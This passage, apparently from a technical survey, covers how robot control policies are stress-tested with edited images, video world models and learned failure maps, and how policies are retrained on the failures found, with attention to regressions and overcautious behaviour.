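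Testers can avoid most of this work by starting from real photographs. They can edit the photographs and measure how the policy's network responds, or they can use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after given actions. Most of the policies in this section learned by imitating demonstrations.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how much a change in the scene will hurt a policy without running the robot in the changed scene. Their method, RoboART, uses images recorded at the start of ordinary rollouts. For each change, it goes through these steps:

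1. Give an image editor a written instruction, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat.
2. Generate four edited versions of each image. A vision-language model picks the best one, or discards the image if no version matches the instruction.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and record its embedding, a list of numbers inside the network that summarizes the input.
4. Measure the distance from this embedding to those of the most similar training images.
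5. Count the share of edited images whose distance exceeds a threshold.

If $\alpha_f$ is the share of images above the threshold for change $f$, the predicted success rate is

$$\hat{R}_f = 1-\alpha_f$$

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that this formula is correct for ordinary scenes. Their policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so about 35% of ordinary images must exceed the threshold and count as unusual. If 90 of 100 edited images of a raised table exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

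They tested two policies that pick up objects with a real arm: a standard diffusion policy and a hybrid that handed longer movements to a planner. Both learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations that a motion planner generated. The twelve changes were three colors of lighting, three table colors, four added objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. Each policy had at least 20 real trials per change, for a total of more than 500.

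Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person near the table made almost no difference. The drop would have been hard to guess, because the demonstrations included many object positions and might have prepared the policy for a different height. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more than the person.

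| Policy | Average error in the predicted success rate | Rank correlation across the twelve changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Standard diffusion | 0.19 | 0.7 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which seems generous. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 trials will be off by about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's error could therefore be mostly noise in the real trials, but the other policy's error is too large for that. An error of 19 percentage points is too large for deciding whether a policy is ready for use, but the rankings are accurate enough to help a tester decide which changes to try first on the robot.

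The weakest step is probably the assumption that unusual images lead to failure, since a policy can cope with an unusual image and fail on a familiar one. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited images with real photographs of the changed scenes, the errors were 0.20 and 0.21, so more realistic editing might not help much. But this check is noisy because it used about 20 photographs per change instead of 100 edited images.

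The edited images also have errors. Changing the color of the light doesn't change the shadows. The program edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so the same trash can may have a different shape in each. RoboART also uses only the first moment of a rollout and can't detect changes that are invisible to the camera, such as a heavier object. People choose the list of changes, so RoboART doesn't search for new conditions.

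The predictions were still useful for deciding what new training data to collect. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst, which took about an hour per condition. After retraining, the success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions, and two to five times as high under other lighting and table colors for which they had collected no new data. They compared the retrained policy only with the original, so part of the gain may come from having more data of any kind.

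### Running a policy inside a video model

A world model can simulate a whole rollout instead of one moment. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. The model receives the current images from four cameras, tiled into a single frame, and the movements the policy has chosen, and it generates the next frames. The policy responds to those frames with new movements, so an early mistake affects everything it sees afterward, as it would in reality. People watch the finished video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

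To change a scene, an image editor alters only the overhead photograph. A separate version of Veo 2 then generates matching views for the other three cameras, which addresses RoboART's problem of inconsistent views.

The researchers tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. They used five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in another language. They then tested five of the versions in scenes edited to include a colored cloth, a small plush toy, a large plush toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built real copies of these scenes for comparison. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

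The video model ranked the eight versions accurately. For the best version, it also predicted that plush toys would lower the success rate the least, the colored cloth more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the four changes was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation, which is based on how far apart the real success rates are in pairs the model puts in the wrong order, was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. One swapped pair with real success rates 12 percentage points apart would give the same value, so any mistakes in the ranking were small.

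The predicted success rates were too low, which a correlation doesn't show. Suppose three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on the real robot, but 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in the video model. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is half the true value. A team choosing the best of the three would pick the right one, but a team that requires 75% success would wrongly reject the policy that succeeds 80% of the time. Paired real trials, as in SureSim, can correct the average predicted success rate.

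Errors in the videos probably explain at least part of the gap. The model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such an error is more likely to make a successful rollout fail than to make a failing one succeed. The rollouts also last only eight seconds, so they can't show failures that take longer to develop. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies hard to rank.

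The videos can also show how a policy fails. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved toward a banana. In many of the other failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy likewise reached for an object from its training data.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behavior by generating scenes with a hazard that could be recognized only from the image and the instruction together. In one, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated these scenes with props. However, the study does not report how many predicted failures the real robot did not reproduce, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

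### Longer rollouts and automatic scoring

World models have improved quickly since then. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) runs 30-second rollouts. Small errors normally build up in long videos because the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames. *RoboWorld* reduces this buildup by training the model partly on its own imperfect output.

The evaluation covered eight publicly available policies and started from the first images of trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their performance on real robots. Across 4,186 generated videos, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, slightly below the 0.976 that results from swapping one neighboring pair in a ranking of eight. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics card.

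The scoring method matters because either the policy or the world model may cause a video to show a failure. For example, the robot may pick up the right object, which then vanishes. Jeon and colleagues use a vision-language model to score the robot's progress from 0 to 5 using the fixed cameras. The model also checks for physical errors in the wrist camera's view, where most of them occur. A policy therefore gets credit for what it achieved before the video went wrong. When they scored each video only as a success or a failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922, about what swapping three pairs in the ranking would produce.

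They also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and the correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary scenes, and no robot was tested in a real tunnel, so the correlation doesn't show that the ranking would hold in one. If a different policy would do best there, the high correlation would be a sign that the ranking from the edited images was wrong.

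These studies mostly check averages, but someone running a stress test needs to know whether a particular failure would also happen on the real robot. A model can rank eight policies correctly and still mispredict many individual rollouts. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a study by the video company Runway, also tests only rankings, and Runway says it is still working on accurate success rates.

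### Steering a video model toward bad outcomes

The same action can have several outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill. A world model can generate videos of both outcomes, but a tester who watches only a few may never see a spill. If 5% of the videos show a spill, a tester who watches ten has about a 60% chance of missing it.

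*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the bad outcome directly. Its world models are diffusion models, which generate each video from a long list of random numbers called the initial noise. When the starting images and the robot's actions are fixed, the noise alone determines what happens in the video. StressDream adjusts the noise over 10 or 20 steps to increase the sum of two scores.

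The semantic objective measures whether the bad outcome happens in the video. The tester writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether any coffee beans have spilled on the table. A vision-language model then watches the video, and the score depends on the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

$$C_{\text{sem}}=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

If the probability of "yes" rises from 20% to 90%, the score rises from −1.4 to 2.2. The score changes smoothly, so the program can calculate which small changes to the video would increase it and adjust the noise accordingly.

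The plausibility objective keeps the noise similar to the random noise that the model saw in training. Without it, the search can produce impossible videos, such as one in which a distorted vehicle slides backward. The objective penalizes noise that has the wrong overall length, correlations between its numbers, or a pattern that is stronger at some spatial frequencies than at others. The penalty for length is

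$$C_{\text{norm}}=-\left(\lVert\epsilon\rVert-\sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $D$ is how many numbers it contains. The world model for robot arms uses 57,600 numbers, so the target length is 240. Nearly all random draws have a length between 238 and 242. Noise with a length of 241 therefore loses only 1 point, while noise with a length of 250 loses 100, before the program multiplies the penalty by a weight.

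Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simple simulated car whose steering reverses at random. They knew the car's exact rules, so they could calculate which of 5,000 action sequences might take it into a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without the plausibility objective, it often predicted failures that could not happen.

They then tested StressDream on six tasks for a real robot arm, such as pouring coffee beans into a bowl and placing a knife in a bowl that tips over easily. They trained the world model further on about 150 recordings per task, including failures. They then gave it only the starting images and actions from 100 other recordings in which the robot had failed, and people judged whether each generated video showed a failure. Recall, the share of real failures that the videos also showed, was 54% without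 steering and 94% with StressDream.

### Alarms on runs that succeeded

A program that always predicts failure has a recall of 100%, so high recall alone doesn't make a test useful. StressDream also predicted failures for some recorded runs in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, since a risky movement can succeed by luck. Many of the movements did look risky, but a single success doesn't show how often a movement would fail. A tester could check by repeating the same actions on the real robot. If they fail 30% of the time, ten repeats have a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

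The number of these alarms determines how much work the method creates. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its runs, and the method flags 94% of the failures and 30% of the successes. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 94 failures and 270 successes, so only about a quarter of the alarms would come from failed runs.

StressDream can also miss failures that the world model never learned to generate. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model toward a collision before training it on any crashes, and in one case the other car disappeared from the video. After they trained the model on crash recordings, steering produced collisions. The method therefore relies on the world model to determine what is plausible, and the model may be wrong about the physical world. The method is also slow, because each adjustment of the noise requires a new video, and current models can take several minutes to generate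 one.

The alarms on successful runs were useful for training. Seo and colleagues trained two copies of π0.5 on 40 successful demonstrations per task. One copy weighted all demonstrations equally, while the other gave a weight of 0.1 to those StressDream could turn into failures, so it learned mostly from the safer ones. In 20 real rollouts per task, the equally weighted copy succeeded 39% of the time and the other 71%. The 39% is the success rate after ordinary retraining, not that of the original policy. The experiment did not test reducing the weight of randomly chosen demonstrations, but random choice would be unlikely to produce such a large gain.

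### A learned map of scene variations

Generating a video for every possible change would take too long. *ROBOMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) speeds up the search by learning a map in which each point represents a variation of the scene, then training a second policy to move through the map toward failures.

To build the map, they run the robot policy under some known variations, such as a red table or dim light, and record whether it succeeds. A network converts the camera image and a short description of the change into 512 numbers, which are the variation's coordinates. Training pulls variations with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes apart:

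$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i,j}\begin{cases} d_{ij} & \text{if the outcomes match}\\ \max(0,\ m-d_{ij}) & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two variations and $m$ is the target minimum distance between a success and a failure. If $m$ is 1, two failures that are 0.3 apart add 0.3 to the loss, and a failure and a success at the same distance add 0.7. Training minimizes the total. A second part of training teaches the network to predict success or failure directly.

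The search policy, RoboMD, is trained with reinforcement learning. At each step it picks a point on the map, and the program looks up the outcome of the nearest variation the robot has already tried, so training doesn't require running the robot. RoboMD earns a reward if that outcome was a failure. The reward shrinks if the point is far from any known variation or if RoboMD keeps choosing the same one. After training, the tester can enter a new variation and see how strongly RoboMD favors that part of the map. A strong preference means failure is likely.

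RoboMD learns nothing new about the robot during its search, so it can only assume that a new variation will behave like similar ones. If a black table makes the robot fail for the same reason as other dark tables, the prediction should be accurate. But if a glass table makes it fail because of reflections, and the robot has never seen a reflective surface, the map has no information about that failure.

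Sagar and colleagues tested how well RoboMD could predict the effects of 21 variations it had not seen. In simulation, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task and the policy. The lowest result is only slightly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time if successes and failures were equally common. In another test, RoboMD was given pairs of one success and one failure. It picked out the failure 81% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the best vision-language model. The vision-language models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

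The check on a real robot was very small. RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by how likely a UR5e arm was to fail with them, but it already had data on three of them. The only new prediction was where to place the fourth, a piece of bread, and a random guess would have been right one time in four.

The retraining results are more encouraging, although they also come from simulation. Sagar and colleagues used different sets of failures to retrain a policy that lifts a cube:

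| Failures used for retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | None |
| Those that RoboMD ranked highest | 92.8% | 1.3 GB |
| Three failures | 75.4% | 1.3 GB |
| Six failures | 64.8% | 2.6 GB |
| All known failures | 85.5% | 9.0 GB |

Choosing failures with RoboMD gave the best result with a seventh of the data. Retraining on three, four or five failures improved the policy, but retraining on six left it slightly worse than before. These uneven results suggest that chance plays a considerable part, so confirming the 7-point lead over using all the failures would take several repetitions.

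### False alarms, missed failures and simulator errors

A tester has to check the predictions from all of these methods on the real robot. A false alarm is a predicted failure that doesn't happen in reality, and a missed failure is a real failure where the method predicted success. Some false alarms come from rollouts that fail only because of an error in the simulator.

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
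|---|---|---|
| False alarm from a predictor | Blue light makes the images look unusual, but the policy copes | Run the predicted failure on the robot |
| Failure only in the simulator | An object vanishes from the gripper in a generated video | Watch the video, then run the same scene on the robot |
| Missed failure | A heavier object looks the same as a light one | Run some scenes that the method predicted would be safe |

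Testers often skip the last check, which is to run the robot in scenes where it is predicted to be safe. If they run only predicted failures, they will find false alarms but never missed failures. Suppose a tester picks 20 predicted-safe scenes at random and runs each once. If the policy fails in none of them, its failure rate in such scenes is probably below about 14%, using the usual 95% bound.

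A program can catch some simulator errors before anyone sets up the robot. *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* describes how to measure the uncertainty caused by gaps in a world model's training data, and flag predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. Flagged failures should be listed as unresolved, because uncertainty is also likely to be high in unusual scenes where the real robot does fail.

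### Which failures to try first

A lab may have time for only a few dozen real trials, so the order in which it tests predicted failures matters. It makes sense to start with failures that would do serious harm and are likely to come up in use, such as the robot touching a person's hand. The tester should test one example of each failure mode before a second of any. Between two similar failures, the better choice is the one that two different methods predict, or the one that is easier to recreate accurately.

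Testers need to run each failure case several times, because policies and objects don't behave identically every time. A fault that occurs in a third of runs has about a 13% chance of not appearing in any of five runs. Testers should also alternate these runs with runs in the ordinary scene. If the robot starts failing there too, the cause may be a loose camera or a worn gripper.

The tester can also photograph the recreated scene and compare the photograph with the edited image or the first frame of the video. If the robot succeeds in a scene that doesn't match, the prediction remains untested.

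### Stopping a test safely

Before the first run, the tester should write down the conditions for stopping the robot. For an arm, these might be a maximum contact force and a boundary the gripper must not cross, and for a walking robot, a maximum tilt. A program should enforce them, because an arm moving at one meter per second travels 25 centimeters in the quarter of a second a person might take to react. An operator also needs an emergency stop that works independently of the policy.

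Cutting the power isn't always the safest way to stop a robot, because an arm may drop what it is holding and a walking robot will collapse. It may be safer for an arm to hold its position. For a walking robot, a slack rope from an overhead frame can catch it if it falls without supporting it during the test.

Props reduce the danger further. A foam hand, blunt scissors and a broken laptop would be enough to repeat the two dangerous behaviors from the Veo study. Running the robot slowly is also safer, but it changes the timing and forces, so a success at low speed doesn't rule out a failure at full speed. Slow runs are better for checking the setup.

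The tester must also decide in advance how to count a run that ends early. If the robot crossed a limit in the failure criterion, the run is a failure. If the operator stopped the robot before it crossed a limit, the outcome is unknown, and the tester should report the run separately. If such runs are counted as failures, a cautious operator will make the policy look worse than it is.

### Choosing a few costly tests with a cheaper system

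A tester can also let the results of early real trials determine the later ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, from August 2026, does this with a pair of systems. The target is the expensive one, such as the real robot. The proxy is a cheaper substitute, such as a simulator. The method works as follows:

1. Run a few randomly chosen scenarios on the target.
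2. Train a small model on the results to predict how badly the target will fail in any scenario.
3. From the remaining scenarios, select those that are far from the ones already tested or lie between groups of them.
4. Run the proxy on scenarios near each candidate and use the results to correct the model's prediction.
5. Keep the candidates whose corrected prediction counts as a failure, sort them into groups, and test one from each group on the target.
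6. Add the new results, retrain the model, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The correction in the fourth step resembles SureSim's, but it applies to the area around one scenario instead of the overall average. It also uses the model's predictions in place of real results:

$$\hat{\mu}(x)=\bar{y}_{\text{model}}+\beta\left(\bar{s}_{\text{extra}}-\bar{s}_{\text{paired}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average prediction for a set of scenarios near $x$, $\bar{s}_{\text{paired}}$ is the proxy's average result on the same set, and $\bar{s}_{\text{extra}}$ is the proxy's average result on additional nearby scenarios. The factor $\beta$ depends on how closely the proxy's results follow the model's predictions and is zero if they are unrelated.

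Suppose a walking robot fails when its average speed error exceeds 0.7. The model predicts an error of 0.62 near some command, and the simulator gives 0.50 for the same scenarios. In additional simulations nearby, the average is 0.70. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the corrected prediction is 0.62 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 0.72. This command would now be a candidate for a real test, although the model's prediction alone would have ruled it out.

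The researchers tried this on a four-legged Unitree Go2, with a physics simulator as the proxy. They were limited to 2,000 simulations, at about two seconds each, and only 30 tests on the target. About 60% of the new method's tests found a failure, compared with 50% for an earlier method called BAMS. The difference was clearer for severe failures, those with a speed error of at least 1.0, which occurred in about 20% of the new method's tests and none of BAMS's. These figures are rough because they come from only two repetitions.

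The proxy helps more when it matches the target more closely. In a test of a car's vision system, the proxy was a synthetic copy of real driving scenes, and its correlation with the model's predictions was about 0.5. Using the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%, and raised the trained model's recall of failures from 18% to 49%. In a test of a driving planner, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, and the proxy added little. A tester can therefore check the correlation on a small set of paired trials before running thousands of simulations.

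## Retraining a policy on the failures found

Once a tester has confirmed a set of failures, the usual repair is to train the policy further on the conditions that caused them. Such retraining made ANYmal much harder to topple and reduced the failure rate of the model race car in the *RADIUM* experiments. But retraining can fix only the recorded failures, or replace them with new ones.

### Where the training signal comes from

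A failed rollout shows what not to do, but not what would have worked. *LEAF* (2026) added failed rollouts, labeled as failures, to the training data of two VLAs. Success within three attempts fell in all six comparisons. In one, which used random seeds not used in training, the number of tasks π0.5 solved fell from 7 to 2 out of 31. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the failures replaced successful examples.

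Repairing a policy requires some source of better behavior in the conditions where it fails. Further reinforcement learning lets the policy find that behavior by trial and error, but it requires a reward, a simulator that can recreate the conditions, and many rollouts. It works best when partial progress earns some reward, as it does for walking controllers. If the robot earns reward only for finishing the task and never finishes it, there is nothing to reinforce. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from simulated kitchen tasks, where 400 attempts per task with a standard algorithm produced no successes. That is very few attempts for reinforcement learning, and it might have succeeded with more.

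The policy can also imitate its own rare successes, as the VLAs did in the Q-DEG experiments. This requires only a program that recognizes success, but the policy has to succeed sometimes. New demonstrations don't have this limit. They can come from a person, a motion planner or a program, and they usually take the most work. Teng and colleagues had a coding agent write programs that took over from the VLA π0 shortly before a mistake and finished the task. On the kitchen tasks, these programs produced an average of 139 successes in 400 attempts. The table shows π0's success rate after each kind of retraining, with 50 rollouts per task:

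| Simulated tasks | Before | After imitating its own successes | After adding new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten LIBERO tasks | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Ten MetaWorld tasks | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa kitchen tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

A successful demonstration can still be poor training data. In one LIBERO test, a VLA trained on the programs' unedited movements never succeeded. Teng and colleagues think it failed because the movements were too smooth and repetitive to teach it to recover from small errors. The success rate rose to 81% when they added random noise to the arm's movements, and to 95% when they also removed frames in which the robot stood still and discarded the demonstrations that fit the original VLA's behavior worst.

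Demonstrations also need to be consistent with each other. In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote recovery programs for a simulated household robot. When the agent wrote a separate program for every failure, retraining lowered the robot's score on picking up trash from 0.63 to 0.27, where 1 means it met every goal. The programs had solved similar problems in different ways. With one shared program per failure mode, the score rose to 0.76.

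### The repair procedure

These steps assume that the tester has already removed failures in impossible conditions and those that occur only in the simulator.

1. Group the failures by cause. The visible mistake may come long after the cause, as when a robot drops a cup because of a poor grasp ten seconds earlier. Qi and colleagues put two failures in the same group if the robot gets stuck at the same stage of the task and the same pattern of events leads up to it.
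2. Set aside some failures from every group for testing, and one whole group if there are enough. Keep near copies together. If a fuzzer made 50 failing conditions from one seed, putting some in training and some in the test would make the repair look better than it is.
3. Mix the remaining failures, or the demonstrations that correct them, with ordinary training data. Qi and colleagues use equal amounts of corrective and ordinary data, while the ANYmal controller faced its adversary in only 5% of rollouts. The right share depends on the policy, so try more than one.
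4. Retrain a copy of the policy and keep the original. Give a second copy the same amount of extra training on ordinary data alone, to show how much of any change comes from training longer.
5. Run all three versions on the set-aside failures and on a large number of ordinary conditions, using the same conditions for each.
6. Accept the repair only if it helps on the set-aside failures without causing losses elsewhere.
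7. Search again from scratch, with the original method and at least one other.

*Kintsugi* (2026), a system that repairs rule-based robot programs, applies the sixth step strictly, rejecting any change unless the target task improves and no protected case gets worse. This rule can reject good repairs when outcomes vary by chance. With 20 protected cases, each with a 5% chance of appearing worse when it isn't, a harmless repair would fail the check 64% of the time. A tester can avoid this by instead limiting the total loss in performance across the protected cases.

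Retraining cannot fix some failures. After 38 attempted repairs by *Kintsugi*, a simulated robot still opened a cabinet door in at most 2 of 20 trials, because its motor controller could not make the precise movement required.

### The July 2026 repair experiment

The best evidence for searching again with a different method comes from Kang and colleagues. After their 12-hour comparison of fuzzers, they retrained the two-legged walker separately on the crashes each fuzzer found, then ran every fuzzer on each retrained policy.

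Each training set had 10,000 transitions from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary walking. A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one time step. The program drew each crash transition ten times as often as an ordinary one, so crashes made up just over half of the examples used in training. Retraining used only these recordings, with no new trials of other movements in the failing conditions, which may have limited the gains.

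The table gives the change in the number of crashes each method found after retraining. A minus sign means fewer crashes.

| Source of crashes for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
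| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Retraining the policy on QDFuzz's crashes cut the number that QDFuzz then found by 41.5%, from 2,418 to 1,414. This was the largest improvement for any method tested on its own crashes. But MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than before retraining, an increase that a tester using only QDFuzz would have missed.

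Even the 41.5% is weak evidence that QDFuzz's crashes are good training data. QDFuzz found fewer crashes after retraining on almost any source, and four of the other five sources reduced its count by more than its own crashes did. Its count before retraining was also only a third of its average in the main comparison, although the policy and time limit were the same.

SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes (85), but it was the only source of retraining data that reduced the number of crashes found by every method, with reductions of 2.0% to 79.5%. Every source supplied the same number of crash transitions, so finding more crashes gave a method no advantage. Kang and colleagues attribute SeqDivFuzz's result to its discarding of similar rollouts. Some of its gains are too small to be meaningful. The drop from 85 to 75 crashes in its own search could be chance, and CureFuzz's count barely changed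 whichever source was used. The experiment also covers only one policy on one task, so the ranking of sources may differ elsewhere.

### Regression faults

Kang and colleagues also ran each retrained policy in 1,000 random conditions that they had kept out of the searches. The original policy had failed in 16 of them. Their figures for total failures and regression faults also make it possible to work out how many of the original 16 each repair fixed:

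| Source of crashes for retraining | Failures after retraining | New failures | Original failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 12 |

With SeqDivFuzz, the failure rate stayed at 1.6%, but 14 of the 16 failures were new, a change that comparing the rates alone would have missed. Many rare failures may lie close to the boundary between staying up and falling, so that any small change to the policy moves some conditions across it. If so, the copy retrained on ordinary data alone should show a similar share of new failures, so checking it would help test this explanation.

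After retraining on the crashes QDFuzz found, the policy's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The retrained policy failed in 15 conditions that the original had handled and succeeded in 12 where the original had failed. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size would require about 30,000 rollouts of each policy, which takes a little under an hour per policy at a tenth of a second per rollout.

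The repeated random searches give a larger sample of ordinary conditions. If they ran about as many tests before and after retraining, the walker's true failure rate rose by about 15% after retraining on QDFuzz's crashes and by almost half after retraining on CureFuzz's. The two measures give conflicting results for the policy retrained on random crashes, which failed in 26 of the 1,000 conditions although random testing found 8.1% fewer crashes. That policy would need another test before anyone relied on it.

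An overall rate can also hide worse performance in some situations. *CriticalScenes* (2026) retrained two driving planners on generated near-collisions. One planner's collision rate in a separate simulator fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. This planner hit fewer stationary objects but had slightly more frontal and side collisions. The other planner's rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. That planner had also received a larger set of possible paths, but the larger set alone had raised its rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training.

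### Policies that become too cautious

If retraining includes conditions in which every action leads to failure, the policy can't learn from them which action is better. It may instead learn to move less or more slowly because this reduces the penalty, as when a robot avoids falling by standing still. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in driving, where attackers trained only to cause collisions often create situations that no driver could escape.

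An excessively cautious policy has fewer failures but also gets less done. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained driving policies by reinforcement learning with different sources of dangerous traffic, then tested them all against an aggressive version of its own generator, SAGE:

| Traffic used in training | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Average speed, compared with recorded traffic |
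|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 62% | — |
| Simple rule-based attacks | 33% | 50% | 32% lower |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 2% higher |

Training on the rule-based attacks prevented collisions nearly as well as training on SAGE, but the other two columns show that the policy became slower and completed less of its route. SAGE keeps the attacking vehicle's movements realistic and makes attacks stronger and more frequent as training goes on. It had an advantage in this test because it also generated the test traffic, but the policy trained on it also completed more of its route than the others in traffic from two other generators. A policy trained on one of those generators, CAT, collided in 30% of CAT's own scenarios and 39% of the rule-based ones, which is another case of overfitting to the source of the failures.

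Along with the failure rate, testers should record speed, time to completion and the share of the task finished. They can also remove impossible conditions before training. Mei and colleagues run a rule-based expert driver in generated scenarios and use the results to train the generator to more often produce dangerous situations that a driver can still escape.

### Failure sets that go out of date

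A retrained policy fails in different ways, so a set of known failures becomes less useful each time the policy is retrained. Qi and colleagues used an agent to write programs that recognize each failure mode in a recorded rollout. On the original policies, these programs correctly identified at least 94% of failures across three groups of simulated tasks. After one round of retraining, the same programs identified only 54% to 72%, because many of the remaining failures were of new kinds. After the agent revised the programs, they identified at least 93%.

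If the policy handles nearly all the stored failures but a fresh search still finds new ones as quickly as before, the stored set is out of date. Its failures are still useful for detecting regressions, but further training needs new ones. Qi and colleagues collect new failures in every round and keep the earlier corrections in the training data so the policy doesn't forget them. On one benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, the average success rate rose from 79% to 90% in the first round and to 93% in the second.

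### Training against an adversary from the start

Another way to keep the failures current is to search for them throughout training. One-off repair suits a policy that is expensive to train from scratch, such as a VLA, and makes it easy to compare the policy before and after. Continuous search can expose weaknesses while the policy is still changing quickly, but a bad search can ruin the whole training run. The finished policy also needs an independent test, because it was trained at length against its own adversary.

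*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known early version of training against an adversary. A simulated robot learns to walk while an adversary pushes on its feet, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. They take turns training, each against a fixed version of the other, because the policy could overfit to an adversary that never changed. If the adversary's maximum force is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if the force is too great, the robot can never walk and learns nothing. On four of the five simulated tasks, policies trained this way earned more reward than ordinary ones even with no adversary present.

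Later work found the method unstable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, show that a simulated walker trained this way spent much of its time collapsed or barely moving, when it should have been practicing its gait. They changed the adversary's reward to

$$r_a=-\left(r_p+R(s)\right)$$

where $r_p$ is the walker's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close state $s$ is to a fall, based on measurements such as the height of the torso. Suppose the walker earns 0.2 points while leaning badly, with a risk of 0.5. The adversary then receives −0.7 instead of −0.2, so it does better by easing off until the walker recovers. The adversary used to test ANYmal had the opposite incentive, with extra reward for tipping the robot toward a fall. That makes sense for finding a failure, but a policy in training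 has to stay up long enough to learn something.

Adversarial training has since worked on more realistic robots, including the humanoid that Zhang and colleagues trained. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a two-legged robot with severe random changes to its speed commands. The adversarially trained policy succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 12% for one trained without an adversary.

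### Automatic curricula

An automatic curriculum chooses training conditions that suit the policy's current ability, rather than always the most damaging ones. Researchers have called this unsupervised environment design since 2020. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a game in which a teacher picks the conditions that score highest on some measure of usefulness. Domain randomization is the special case in which every condition scores the same, so the teacher picks at random.

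Many of these methods score a condition by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the policy actually earns. An impossible condition has no regret, because the best possible result there is also a failure. But nobody knows the best possible reward in a complicated task. *PAIRED*, an early method, trains a second policy and estimates regret as the difference between the two policies' rewards. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), current estimates fail to identify challenging conditions, and the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their proposed replacement did better in their experiments.

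A newer score is learnability, which favors conditions that the policy handles only some of the time. If $p$ is the policy's success rate in a condition, the usual formula is

$$\text{learnability}=p(1-p)$$

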